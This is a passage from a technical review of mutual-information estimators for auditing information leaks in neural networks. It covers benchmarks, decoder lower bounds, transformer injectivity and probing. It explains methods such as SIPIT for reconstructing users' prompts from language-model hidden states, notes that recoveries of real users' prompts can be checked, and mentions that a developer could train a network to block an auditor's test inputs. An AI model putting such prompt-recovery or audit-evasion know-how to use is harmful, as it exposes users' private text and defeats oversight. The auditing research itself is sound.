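Here xₛ is x after a time s of adding noise, and g(s) sets how fast the noise is added. A second version, MINDE-J, adds noise to x and t together.

Unrelated errors in the two scores don't cancel, because the formula squares the difference. With too few samples, the estimate can be far too high. On Gaussian data with 8 nats of mutual information and four dimensions on each side, MINDE-C's average estimate was 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. Errors can also lower the estimate if they make the difference between the scores smaller than it should be.

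### The 2026 benchmark

To compare these approaches, Foresti and colleagues built data with known mutual information in two ways. The first starts from a copula, which describes how X and T depend on each other after each has been rescaled to a uniform distribution. The copula determines the mutual information, so reshaping X and T separately with invertible transformations leaves it unchanged. They used Gaussian, heavy-tailed and discrete examples, and trained flows to bend some of the data into circles, crescents and S-shapes. The second way pairs real images by a hidden property, such as class or brightness, whose mutual information is known.

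The benchmark tests seven estimators from three families: two nearest-neighbour methods (KSG and WKL, which estimates entropies from neighbour distances), three critic-based methods (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) and the two versions of MINDE. It describes flow-based estimators but doesn't test them. Two of its co-authors, Franzese and Michiardi, developed MINDE.

The hardest synthetic test had 64 dimensions on each side, 128 nats of mutual information and 100,000 samples. The table gives estimates in nats, averaged over ten runs.

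| Data | KSG | WKL | MINE | MINDE-C | MINDE-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.0 | 60.7 | 9.5 | 99.6 | 103.1 |
| Same copula, uniform values | 4.5 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 50.1 | 30.9 |
| Smoothed uniform | 8.8 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 34.4 |
| Log-gamma-exponential | 9.3 | 138.1 | 9.4 | 71.7 | 287.5 |

InfoNCE returned 6.24 nats every time, which equals ln 512 and appears to be the ceiling set by its batch size. WKL came close to 128 nats on one kind of data, but its individual runs had a standard deviation of about 19 nats.

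The first two rows have the same dependence between variables and differ only in the shape of each variable's distribution, yet MINDE-C recovered half as much information in the second. Foresti and colleagues attribute the gap to the edges of the uniform distribution, where the density drops abruptly and the score is hard to learn. They made the uniform data by rescaling each Gaussian variable, so an analyst could avoid the problem by reversing that step, but an auditor of a trained network wouldn't know which rescaling makes the activations easy to model.

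With one to three dimensions and up to 10 nats, however, nearest-neighbour methods generally beat the critics when mutual information was high, with far less computation. On log-gamma-exponential data with 10 nats, WKL's average error was 1.1 nats, compared with 1.6 for MINDE-C and 4.4 for MINE. Bending the data with flows made every estimator worse. At 5 nats, MINDE-C's error was 0.4 on Gaussian data and 1.1 on circles. Network layers also bend their inputs, so the results on bent data are more relevant to an audit than those on plain Gaussian data.

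The image tests used 50,000 pairs of raw MNIST digits. In one version, two correlated random numbers set the brightness of the two images. These are the average errors in nats:

| True value | MINE | NWJ | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 |

KSG, WKL and InfoNCE exceeded the time limit on these images, and MINDE-J was numerically unstable. MINE did better than MINDE-C at 2 and 3 nats, but MINDE-C was clearly better at 5. Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner" among the three families.

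### Compressing the data first

In the brightness test, all the shared information is in the brightness of each image. An analyst who knew this could give KSG just two columns of brightness values, a far easier problem. Foresti and colleagues did something similar with the CIFAR-10 photographs after the critics failed completely on the raw pixels. They trained a network to reduce each photograph to 16 numbers, then used those numbers to estimate the information shared by photographs of the same class.

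For true values up to 2.3 nats, KSG's error was then at most 0.01 nats, and none of the three critics was off by more than 0.03. With 512 numbers per photograph, the critics' errors were at most 0.05. MINDE-C was off by up to 0.23 nats with 16 numbers and became unstable with 512. WKL detected none of the information, so its error equalled the true value. The researchers recommend compression even for neural estimators, which might have been expected to find the relevant features without it.

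Compression can hide a leak from an auditor because, by the data processing inequality, it can remove information but not add it. In the CIFAR-10 test, the paired photographs shared only their class, and the 16 numbers evidently preserved it. An auditor, however, doesn't know what form a leak takes. If a compressor learns to keep only what matters for the declared concepts, it may discard the undeclared content, and even an accurate estimate on its output would then miss the leak.

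### Why estimates level off

Every estimator in the benchmark underestimated high values on some of the data, even in low dimensions. Foresti and colleagues identify three causes besides the number of samples.

One problem is numerical instability. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁶ share only 6.56 nats. An error of one millionth in that correlation lowers the estimate by about 0.35 nats or, if it rounds the correlation up to exactly 1, makes it infinite. The sensitivity to such errors grows roughly as e^(2I), where I is the mutual information in nats. Foresti and colleagues take 10⁻⁶ as the approximate precision of 32-bit arithmetic and point out that their estimates levelled off at similar values. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which raises the limit to about 8 nats. With 64-bit numbers it is about 18. The limit applies to each pair of variables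 separately, so 64 pairs with 2 nats each are unaffected.

The second cause is the variance of the data. Mutual information is the average of log [p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))] over all pairs, and this log ratio can vary widely from pair to pair. Suppose an interface passes the same message for 999 inputs in 1,000 but reveals 500 bits about the remaining one. The mutual information is about 0.51 bits. An auditor who knew the exact formula and averaged it over 1,000 random pairs would have a standard error of 0.51 bits, as large as the value itself. The sample would have a 37% chance of containing no revealing pair. In the benchmark's version of this situation, the estimates were mostly too low rather than scattered. Foresti and colleagues attribute this to the estimators' failure to learn the rare part of the distribution.

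The third cause is sensitivity to small amounts of noise, which especially affects MINDE because its network is trained only on data with at least a little noise added. Consider two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which share 10 nats. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3% of the signal to each reduces this to 5.4 nats. Starting from a lower noise level recovers some of the loss but requires more samples. At a noiseless interface with continuous inputs, where the true value is infinite, the estimate would therefore depend on the starting noise level.

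### Does every estimator need exponentially many samples?

Foresti and colleagues go further and state that the samples needed grow exponentially with the mutual information for all distribution-free estimators, which assume nothing about the distribution. They support this with an example in which X is uniform between 0 and 1 and T identifies which of n equal intervals contains X. The mutual information I is ln n, so seeing every value of T takes at least n = e^I samples. They add that a distribution-free estimator can't return more than ln N from N samples.

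The example doesn't establish the general claim. An estimator can estimate the entropy of T without seeing every value of T. McAllester and Stratos cite work by Valiant and Valiant in which a number of samples proportional to n/ln n is enough for a variable with at most n possible values. An estimator can also return more than ln N. With 100 samples, ln N is 4.6 nats, and MINDE-C returned 360 nats.

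McAllester and Stratos's theorem implies a worst-case version of the claim, but far fewer samples may be enough for particular data. Foresti and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed maximum steepness, the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows linearly with the dimension of X and sublinearly with the mutual information. In their 64-dimensional Gaussian test, each dimension carried only 2 nats, so the scores stayed fairly smooth, and 100,000 samples were enough to recover about 100 nats. If one dimension carries all the information, the steepness grows roughly as e^(2I) and the advantage disappears. An auditor would therefore have to know how the information is spread across an interface before relying on this result.

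### Accuracy bought with assumptions

Other estimators need fewer samples because they assume more. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) restrict only the dependence between X and T. They train separate flows for X and T and replace every output by its rank among the samples, which makes the values uniform. They then fit the dependence with a mixture of K Gaussian copulas, doubling K until the fit to held-out data stops improving. The estimate is the average logarithm of the fitted copula density.

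With K = 1, this method would miss the dependence in the coin-toss example, as the Gaussian flow does, but two components, one with positive and one with negative correlation, can detect it. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value given unlimited data, flexible enough flows and enough components. They don't show how large the error is for a given sample.

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) train a network to take a whole dataset as input and return its mutual information. They generated 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information from 16 families of distributions, with 10 to 500 samples each and 2 to 32 dimensions. An ideal network trained to minimise squared error would return the average mutual information of the training distributions that could have produced the sample, so the choice of training distributions is a hidden assumption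 about the data.

The table shows how much that assumption matters in their test, using mean squared errors for datasets of 300 to 500 samples. CCA is a classical method based on linear correlations, and Latent-MI compresses both sides with a network before applying KSG.

| Estimator | Families in MIST's training data | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 |
| CCA | 6.7 | 12 |
| Vector copulas | 16 | 24 |
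| MINDE | 25 | 36 |
| KSG | 27 | 43 |
| Latent-MI | 30 | 46 |

MIST had the lowest error in both columns, but its error was about 30 times higher on unfamiliar families. More samples didn't reduce that error, which was 8.0 with 10 to 100 samples and 8.8 with 300 to 500. Gritsai and colleagues call KSG the next-best method, although CCA and vector copulas did better here. They acknowledge that MIST isn't guaranteed to converge to the true value. It also failed the data processing and additivity tests that Song and Ermon designed. All the test data came from the same software as the training data, so a real network's activations could differ from the training data even more than the unfamiliar families did.

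A stronger assumption makes very large systems manageable. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, study biological neurons, each either active or silent, in animals that see one of 32 stimuli. N neurons give 32 × 2^N combinations of stimulus and response, far too many to count when N is large. They assume that the neurons respond independently once the stimulus is fixed, so the model needs only 32 × N firing probabilities, which they measure one neuron at a time.

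The estimate is the average of the logarithm of p(response|stimulus)/p(response) over 10,000 draws of a stimulus and the model's response to it. Repeating the calculation on fractions of the data and extrapolating to an unlimited amount corrects for limited recordings. On artificial neurons that satisfy the assumption, the results closely match an exact formula. In recordings of 8,991 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, 613 neurons were enough to come within 1% of the maximum of 5 bits.

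The assumption held up well in that recording, where the model correctly predicted the correlations between neurons. It failed in the salamander retina, where the model missed strong correlations. Li and colleagues say the next step is to use richer models.

When the assumption fails, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose two stimuli are equally likely, and one unit is active 90% of the time for the first and 10% for the second. A second unit that copies the first adds no information, so the true value stays at 0.53 bits, but the model counts the copy as independent evidence and gives 0.74. Now suppose the first unit is active at random, and the second matches it for one stimulus and does the opposite for the other. Each unit is active half the time under both stimuli, so the model's estimate is zero, although the two units together identify the stimulus exactly. Comparing predicted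 and measured correlations across all the data wouldn't reveal this error, because both are zero.

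## Proving a large transfer by decoding inputs the auditor chose

Every estimator of mutual information so far depends on assumptions about the data that an auditor can't confirm from a log of pairs. But an auditor who can submit inputs can draw each one from a distribution they chose, so that H(X) is known, and then test whether a decoder that sees only T can tell which input produced it. A hundred successful trials can prove that more than 900 bits cross the interface, whereas no distribution-free method could guarantee more than about 21 bits from 100 samples.

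### From a decoder's loss to a lower bound

A decoder here is any procedure that reads T and assigns a probability q(x|t) to each possible input. Its average log loss is

average of [−log q(x|t)] = H(X|T) + average of D(p(x|t) ‖ q(x|t))

The divergence is never negative, so the loss is never below H(X|T). Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), it follows that

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) − average of [−log q(x|t)]

This is the decoder bound that Barber and Agakov published in 2003, for inputs of known entropy. It is exact when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones, and any flaw in the decoder only lowers the result. The difference-of-entropies estimator lacks this guarantee because it has to estimate H(X).

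Poole and colleagues derive the critic-based bounds from this decoder-based bound by using the critic's scores to reweight p(x) into a decoder. H(X) then cancels out, so it need not be known. However, a normalising term remains that must be estimated from samples, and it causes the high variance of the DV and NWJ estimates. They also note that when H(X) is unknown, the decoder's loss can still be used to compare how much two sets of values reveal about the same inputs. But a lower loss at one interface may only mean that its decoder is better.

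The decoder can use the network's weights, a copy of the network and unlimited computing time. Its only information about the particular input must come through T.

### A thousand random bits

Suppose the auditor generates each input X by tossing a fair coin 1,000 times, so that X is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely strings and H(X) is exactly 1,000 bits. The decoder outputs one string, and the auditor checks whether it equals X.

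Fano's inequality turns the error rate into a bound. If there are M equally likely inputs and the decoder is wrong with probability e, then

I(X;T) ≥ log M − h(e) − e log(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. This is a special case of the Barber–Agakov bound. Take a decoder that gives its best guess a probability of 1 − e and spreads the remaining e evenly over the other M − 1 inputs. Its average loss is exactly h(e) + e log(M − 1).

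Suppose a decoder recovers the exact string in 990 of 1,000 trials. If its true error rate were 1.7% or more, it would make 10 errors or fewer less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The error term lowers the bound by 17 bits and h(e) lowers it by 0.12, so at least about 983 bits cross. At 99% confidence, which McAllester and Stratos use in their theorem, the bound is about 980 bits, compared with the theorem's limit of 27 bits for 1,000 samples.

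| Fresh trials | Exact recoveries | Error rate below (95% confidence) | Bits proved | Distribution-free limit, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5.8% | 941 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 970 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 1.7% | 983 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 53% | about 470 | 27 |

Even a decoder that fails half the time proves a large transfer. The interface might carry everything about some strings and nothing about the others, but the average transfer would still be close to 500 bits.

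Fano's inequality treats every failed decoding as total ignorance, so it ignores how many bits the decoder got right. A decoder that gets each bit of a 1,000-bit string right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would recover the complete string about once in 23,000 trials, and an exact-match test would prove nothing. If the decoder instead assigns 99% probability to each bit it predicts, its average log loss is 81 bits per string, and the Barber–Agakov bound is 919 bits.

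A decoder that gives the true input a probability near zero has a very large log loss on that trial, and a sample can miss such trials. The auditor can limit the loss to 1,007 bits per trial by mixing the decoder's probabilities with a 1% share of the uniform distribution. With this limit, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 39 bits for 1,000 trials at 95% confidence, so an observed average loss of 81 bits would prove a transfer of about 880 bits.

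### Why the limit theorem does not apply

The proof of the theorem's limit uses an impostor whose inputs all come from a fixed list, which keeps H(X) low. An auditor who generated the inputs by coin tosses knows they didn't come from such a list.

The remaining possibility is that the inputs are random but T carries little information about them. If T could take only 2⁹⁰⁰ values, a fixed decoder could give at most 2⁹⁰⁰ answers. It would be right for at most one string in 2¹⁰⁰, so even a single success would be almost impossible.

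This argument holds only if the auditor fixes the decoder before drawing the test strings, because a decoder tuned on the test pairs could store them in a table and look up the answers. An auditor who tries 20 decoders on the same trials and reports the best must also allow for 20 chances of a lucky result, for instance by using 99.75% confidence for each.

If the auditor's software expands a 64-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string, that string has at most 64 bits of entropy, however random it looks. The impostor can then pass the test again, using a list of 2⁶⁴ strings. To claim 983 bits without further assumptions, the auditor needs a physical source of randomness. With a cryptographic generator, the auditor must also assume that neither the network nor the decoder can exploit the generator's structure.

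### Language models keep distinct prompts distinct

Language models are a good place to try this because an auditor can easily generate random sequences of tokens, and because a theorem describes what to expect. The standard design for language models is the causal transformer, in which each position in a text reads only itself and earlier positions. At each layer, the model holds a vector for each token, called a hidden state, and it predicts the next token from the final layer's state at the last position. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, the map from prompts to this last-position state is injective, meaning that any two different prompts give different states.

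Their proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts:

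- If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switch off every layer. The last state is then just the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and the auditor can choose these to differ.
- If the prompts first differ at an earlier position, set one attention head so that the last position reads almost entirely from there.

There are finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, so the weights that merge at least one pair also have zero total volume. Random initialization avoids them with probability one. Training doesn't lead into them either, because a gradient descent step can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

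The theorem requires starting weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also requires real-analytic components, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. All 18 language models in the paper's survey use activation functions that qualify. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods such as Adam. The proof does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision training.

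For such a model, I(X;T) equals H(X) for any distribution of prompts, even when T is only the last state. But the theorem concerns exact real numbers. The weights a computer can store form a finite set, which has no volume either, so a "probability one" result doesn't strictly cover any network that runs on one. A developer could also create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

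Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared the last states of all 5 billion pairs in each model, and found no matches. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end. For two models, they then took the ten prompts whose states were closest, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs, again finding no collisions.

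Another test used 10,000 different passages, each followed by the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" every time, yet the last states were clearly different from one another. An auditor who looked only at the prediction could not tell that the state also identifies the passage.

These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts. If X is drawn uniformly from the 100,000 prompts, the absence of collisions shows that all 16.6 bits of X's entropy cross the interface.

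Rounding can create collisions, depending on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models at 8-bit and 4-bit precision and found no collisions. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. In his tests, the distance between the hardest pairs to separate, relative to the number of tokens in which they differed, also shrank as prompts grew longer.

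### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

An injective map can still be impractical to invert. SIPIT, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, makes inversion practical by using the hidden states at every position of a chosen layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of n tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most nV trials, while trying every prompt would take Vⁿ. The algorithm uses a gradient to choose which candidates to try first. It tolerates noise in each state up to half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens.

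On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. SIPIT was just as accurate on 10-token prompts with two larger models with 4-bit weights, trying fewer than 0.22% of the possible tokens on average.

One test of SIPIT comes close to the auditor's experiment. GPT-2 was run on 50 sequences of 100 random tokens, and SIPIT recovered all 50 exactly. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so if each was equally likely, a sequence has 1,562 bits of entropy. With no failures in 50 trials, the error rate is below about 5.8% at 95% confidence, and Fano's inequality then implies that T carries at least 1,470 bits about the input. T consists of 100 vectors here, so this is about 15 bits per position.

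The result doesn't extend to the last state alone. The theorem implies that this single vector identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't give an efficient way to recover the prompt from it and leave that to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small. SIPIT tests an actual token at every step. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's state matches the target, and only then looks for the nearest tokens and checks them in order. On 10-token prompts from C4, a collection of web text, its success depended heavily on the settings:

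| Optimisation steps per token | Candidate tokens checked | Prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

With the settings that used the least compute, it recovered only 10% of prompts from Wikipedia. On a shared set of 100 C4 prompts, the most thorough settings recovered 96% and took 31 seconds per token, while SIPIT recovered 100% and took 0.65 seconds per token.

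Most failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. Many of these tokens have nearly parallel vectors, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong one. Names, numbers and technical terms were easier to recover, and they are more likely to be sensitive.

The slower method includes a check for failed recoveries. After choosing a token, it runs that token through the model and measures the distance from the result to the target state. This distance, summed over a prompt, was about ten billion times larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. An auditor who drew the inputs doesn't need this check, but someone who has obtained the hidden states of real users' prompts can use it to see which recoveries are correct.

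The 97.5% success rate can't be converted into bits, because nobody knows the entropy of ten tokens of web text. The study also covers only one small model and short English prompts, and it tests no defences.

### How much one vector can be made to carry

SIPIT reads the states that a model produces in ordinary use. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a single vector could carry if it were designed for the purpose. The researchers placed one adjustable vector in front of a language model with fixed weights. For each text, they optimised the vector until the model, acting as the decoder, predicted that text from it.

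A text counted as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, one vector held up to 1,568 tokens from books, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. An ordinary input vector represents one of the model's roughly 128,000 possible tokens, which takes 17 bits to specify.

The number of tokens stored varied with the text, but the reduction in the model's log loss was more stable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction averaged 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 on random words. The vector stored a text perfectly if the model's loss on that text without the vector was below a model-specific threshold. For harder texts, the vector reduced the loss by a roughly constant number of bits. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors.

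Kuratov and colleagues also give a simple ceiling. A vector with d numbers of b bits each holds at most d × b bits, so it can specify at most

d × b / log₂ V

tokens from a vocabulary of size V. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 numbers at 16-bit precision, this is 32,768 bits or 1,931 tokens. The measured reduction on books was about 2,120 bits, 6% of the ceiling.

Like the difference-of-entropies estimate, the reduction in log loss isn't a proven lower bound, because the model's loss without the vector can be higher than the entropy of the text. For random words, an auditor could replace that loss with the known entropy, and the Barber–Agakov bound would then apply. The entropy is 16.6 bits per word if each word is drawn uniformly from a list of 100,000, as in this experiment.

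Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, object to the 99% criterion because Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens each time it predicted the next one. When the model generates the text by itself, one early mistake disrupts everything after it. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,568 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.96% with the correct earlier tokens supplied but averaged 40% without them.

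They therefore added one token at a time until they could no longer get a perfect reconstruction within a fixed number of optimisation steps. One vector then held 1,438 tokens on average, all of which the model could generate unaided. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions raised the average to 1,697.

This objection applies to a test based on exact recovery but not to one based on log loss. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct earlier ones, so supplying those earlier tokens is the right way to compute q(x|t). If the decoder generates unaided, a wrong first token makes exact recovery fail, but under log loss the error adds only that token's loss to the total.

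Optimised vectors show how much an interface can be made to carry, which may be far more than it carries in normal operation. Kuratov and colleagues report that trained encoders, which compress texts without running a separate search for each one, can losslessly compress only about ten tokens into each vector. Tarasov and colleagues found that adding an optimised vector made models worse at answering questions, even with the original text still in the prompt. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a model can use the content for anything else.

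### Ordinary inputs and failed decoders

A decoding test measures I(X;T) only for the auditor's distribution of inputs. A network might pass random strings intact but discard most of the detail in a patient's scan, or the reverse. A developer who expects the auditor to use random strings could train the network to block them.

Drawing at random from the bird classifier's 11,788 photographs can never prove that more than 13.5 bits cross. The auditor could prove more by crafting images, if they can set each of the 112 logits to any one of four clearly separate levels. They would draw a random 224-bit message, two bits per logit, build the matching image and read the message back from the logits. Reliable recovery would prove that nearly 224 bits cross. The 112 yes-or-no concepts account for at most 112 of those bits, so about half would be undeclared. This would establish that the interface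 has room for a large leak, but ordinary bird photographs might use little of that capacity.

For text, the auditor can sample prompts from a language model and record each prompt's probability p(x). These prompts resemble human writing much more than random tokens do. The average of log q(x|t) − log p(x) is then a lower bound on I(X;T) for that model's text.

A decoder's failure doesn't prove that information is absent. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method that they adapted to this task, on GPT-2 Small's hidden states. It recovered none of the prompts, although SIPIT recovered all of them. An auditor who had only HardPrompts would have had a lower bound of zero bits for an interface that passes the entire input. Better algorithms don't remove the problem, because T could hold an encrypted copy of X that contains every bit of it but that no practical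 decoder could read without the key.

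## Probes and the information a limited reader can use

Auditors often want to know about one property rather than the whole input, for example whether a diagnostic network's activations reveal a patient's sex. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the property Y from the values T at an interface. The auditor runs the network on inputs with known Y, records T for each, trains the probe on some of the pairs (t, y) and tests it on the rest.

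A good score depends on both the probe and the interface, and researchers who study language models have argued for years about how to separate their contributions. Mutual information doesn't settle the argument, because it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. Usable information, or V-information, instead limits the reader to a stated family V of predictors.

### Why a probe can't find where information is

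Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate I(T;Y), then show that theory already gives the answer. Let X be a sentence and Y a grammatical property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Let T be the vectors that BERT, an early language model, computes for the words in context. If no two sentences get the same vectors, some function g recovers X from T. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives

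I(X;Y) ≥ I(T;Y) ≥ I(g(T);Y) = I(X;Y)

These quantities are therefore all equal, as they are at any deterministic interface that maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs. T contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about English rather than BERT.

The argument assumes that every sentence has its own vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors. They ignore the finite precision of computers. A later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues supports the assumption for causal transformers but doesn't cover BERT, which reads text in both directions.

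Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that larger probes are better. The decoder bound works for a property as well as for the whole input, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest lower bound on I(T;Y). This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple so that they read the property from T instead of learning the task themselves. They argue that there is no difference between the two, since a probe can learn the task only by using information in T.

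Pimentel and colleagues tested this in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For comparison, they also probed fastText vectors, which don't change with a word's context. On parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five languages, and in Turkish its estimate was 0.13 bits lower. The true difference can't be negative, because a BERT vector identifies the word and hence its fastText vector. With limited training data, the probes hadn't learned to extract all the information in BERT's vectors. On the grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven languages, with the largest gap, 0.55 bits, in English. They concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, though they didn't offer a measure of it.

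Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, yet only the plain text is useful to a reader without the key. Similarly, a table that assigns each sentence a unique integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT does.

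The disagreement is about what a probe is for. If an auditor wants to know what an attacker with unlimited resources could learn from T, Pimentel and colleagues' theorem gives the answer without a probe. But if the auditor is concerned about a particular reader, such as the next layer or a company that buys the activations, they have to specify what that reader can compute.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of predictors. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the values of Y, either after seeing t or with no input at all. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach or approach:

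H_V(Y|T) = minimum over f in V of the average of [−log f(y|t)]

H_V(Y) = the same minimum when f receives no input

The V-information from T to Y is the improvement that T allows:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

The predictor family V must allow a predictor to ignore its input. V-information is then never negative, and it is zero if T and Y are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

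For example, let T be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and let Y record whether T is 0. Y is "yes" half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. T determines Y, so I(T;Y) is also 1 bit.

A logistic probe gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^−(at+b)), which cannot both rise and fall as t increases. The correct probability is 0 at t = −1, 1 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1. By symmetry, slopes a and −a give the same loss, and the loss is convex, so the best slope is zero. The probe then gives "yes" a probability of ½ for every input, and its loss is 1 bit. If the probe also receives T² as an input, it can assign a high probability when T² is 0 and a low one when T² is 1, which brings its loss as close to zero as we like.

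| Family V | V-information about Y |
|---|---|
| Logistic probe on T | 0 bits |
| One threshold on T, with any probability on each side | 0.31 bits |
| Logistic probe on T and T² | 1 bit |
| Every possible predictor | 1 bit |

T² is computed from T, so adding it can't raise the mutual information, but it raises the logistic probe's V-information from 0 to 1 bit. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it explains how a network's layers can make a label easier to predict without new information.

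V-information also depends on direction. In this example, a logistic probe can't predict Y from T, but a multiclass logistic probe can predict T from Y as well as possible. T is 0 when Y is "yes", and −1 or 1 with equal probability when Y is "no". Knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about T from 1.5 bits to 0.5, so I_V(Y→T) is 1 bit while I_V(T→Y) is 0. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme case, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

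V-information never exceeds I(T;Y) if the family can output every fixed distribution over the labels, as an ordinary classifier can, but it can exceed I(T;Y) for other families. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression with a fixed Gaussian error, V-information equals R², the fraction of variance explained, times the variance of Y. Recording Y in millimetres instead of centimetres therefore makes V-information 100 times larger without changing the mutual information.

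### What the estimation guarantee is worth

Xu and colleagues also prove that V-information can be estimated from N samples. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N samples. It usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for more flexible families.

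The complexity term can make the guarantee useless even for small probes. Suppose a probe has 1,000 weights stored at 8 bits each, so the family has 2^8000 members, and no probe in it may assign a probability below 0.1%. With a million samples and 95% confidence, the other term is only 0.04 nats. But a standard bound on R for finite families makes the complexity term about 2.9 nats, or 4.2 bits, which is more than the 3.6 bits of entropy that English part-of-speech tags had in Pimentel and colleagues' data.

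An auditor can avoid the complexity term by testing a trained probe on fresh data, but the result supports only a lower bound on V-information.

Xu and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's limit of about 2 ln N on lower bounds for mutual information. A V-information estimate gives a lower bound on I(T;Y) for any distribution only if the predictive family includes every distribution over Y. If Y has e^500 possible values, a family that large is too complex for the guarantee to be useful. With a few dozen labels, I(T;Y) is at most a few bits, so the limit hardly matters.

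### Control tasks

Before V-information, researchers tried to correct for the probe's own abilities. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used it every time the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

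They probed ELMo, an early language model with a layer of word vectors and two layers that take context into account. The table shows the results for the first of those two layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

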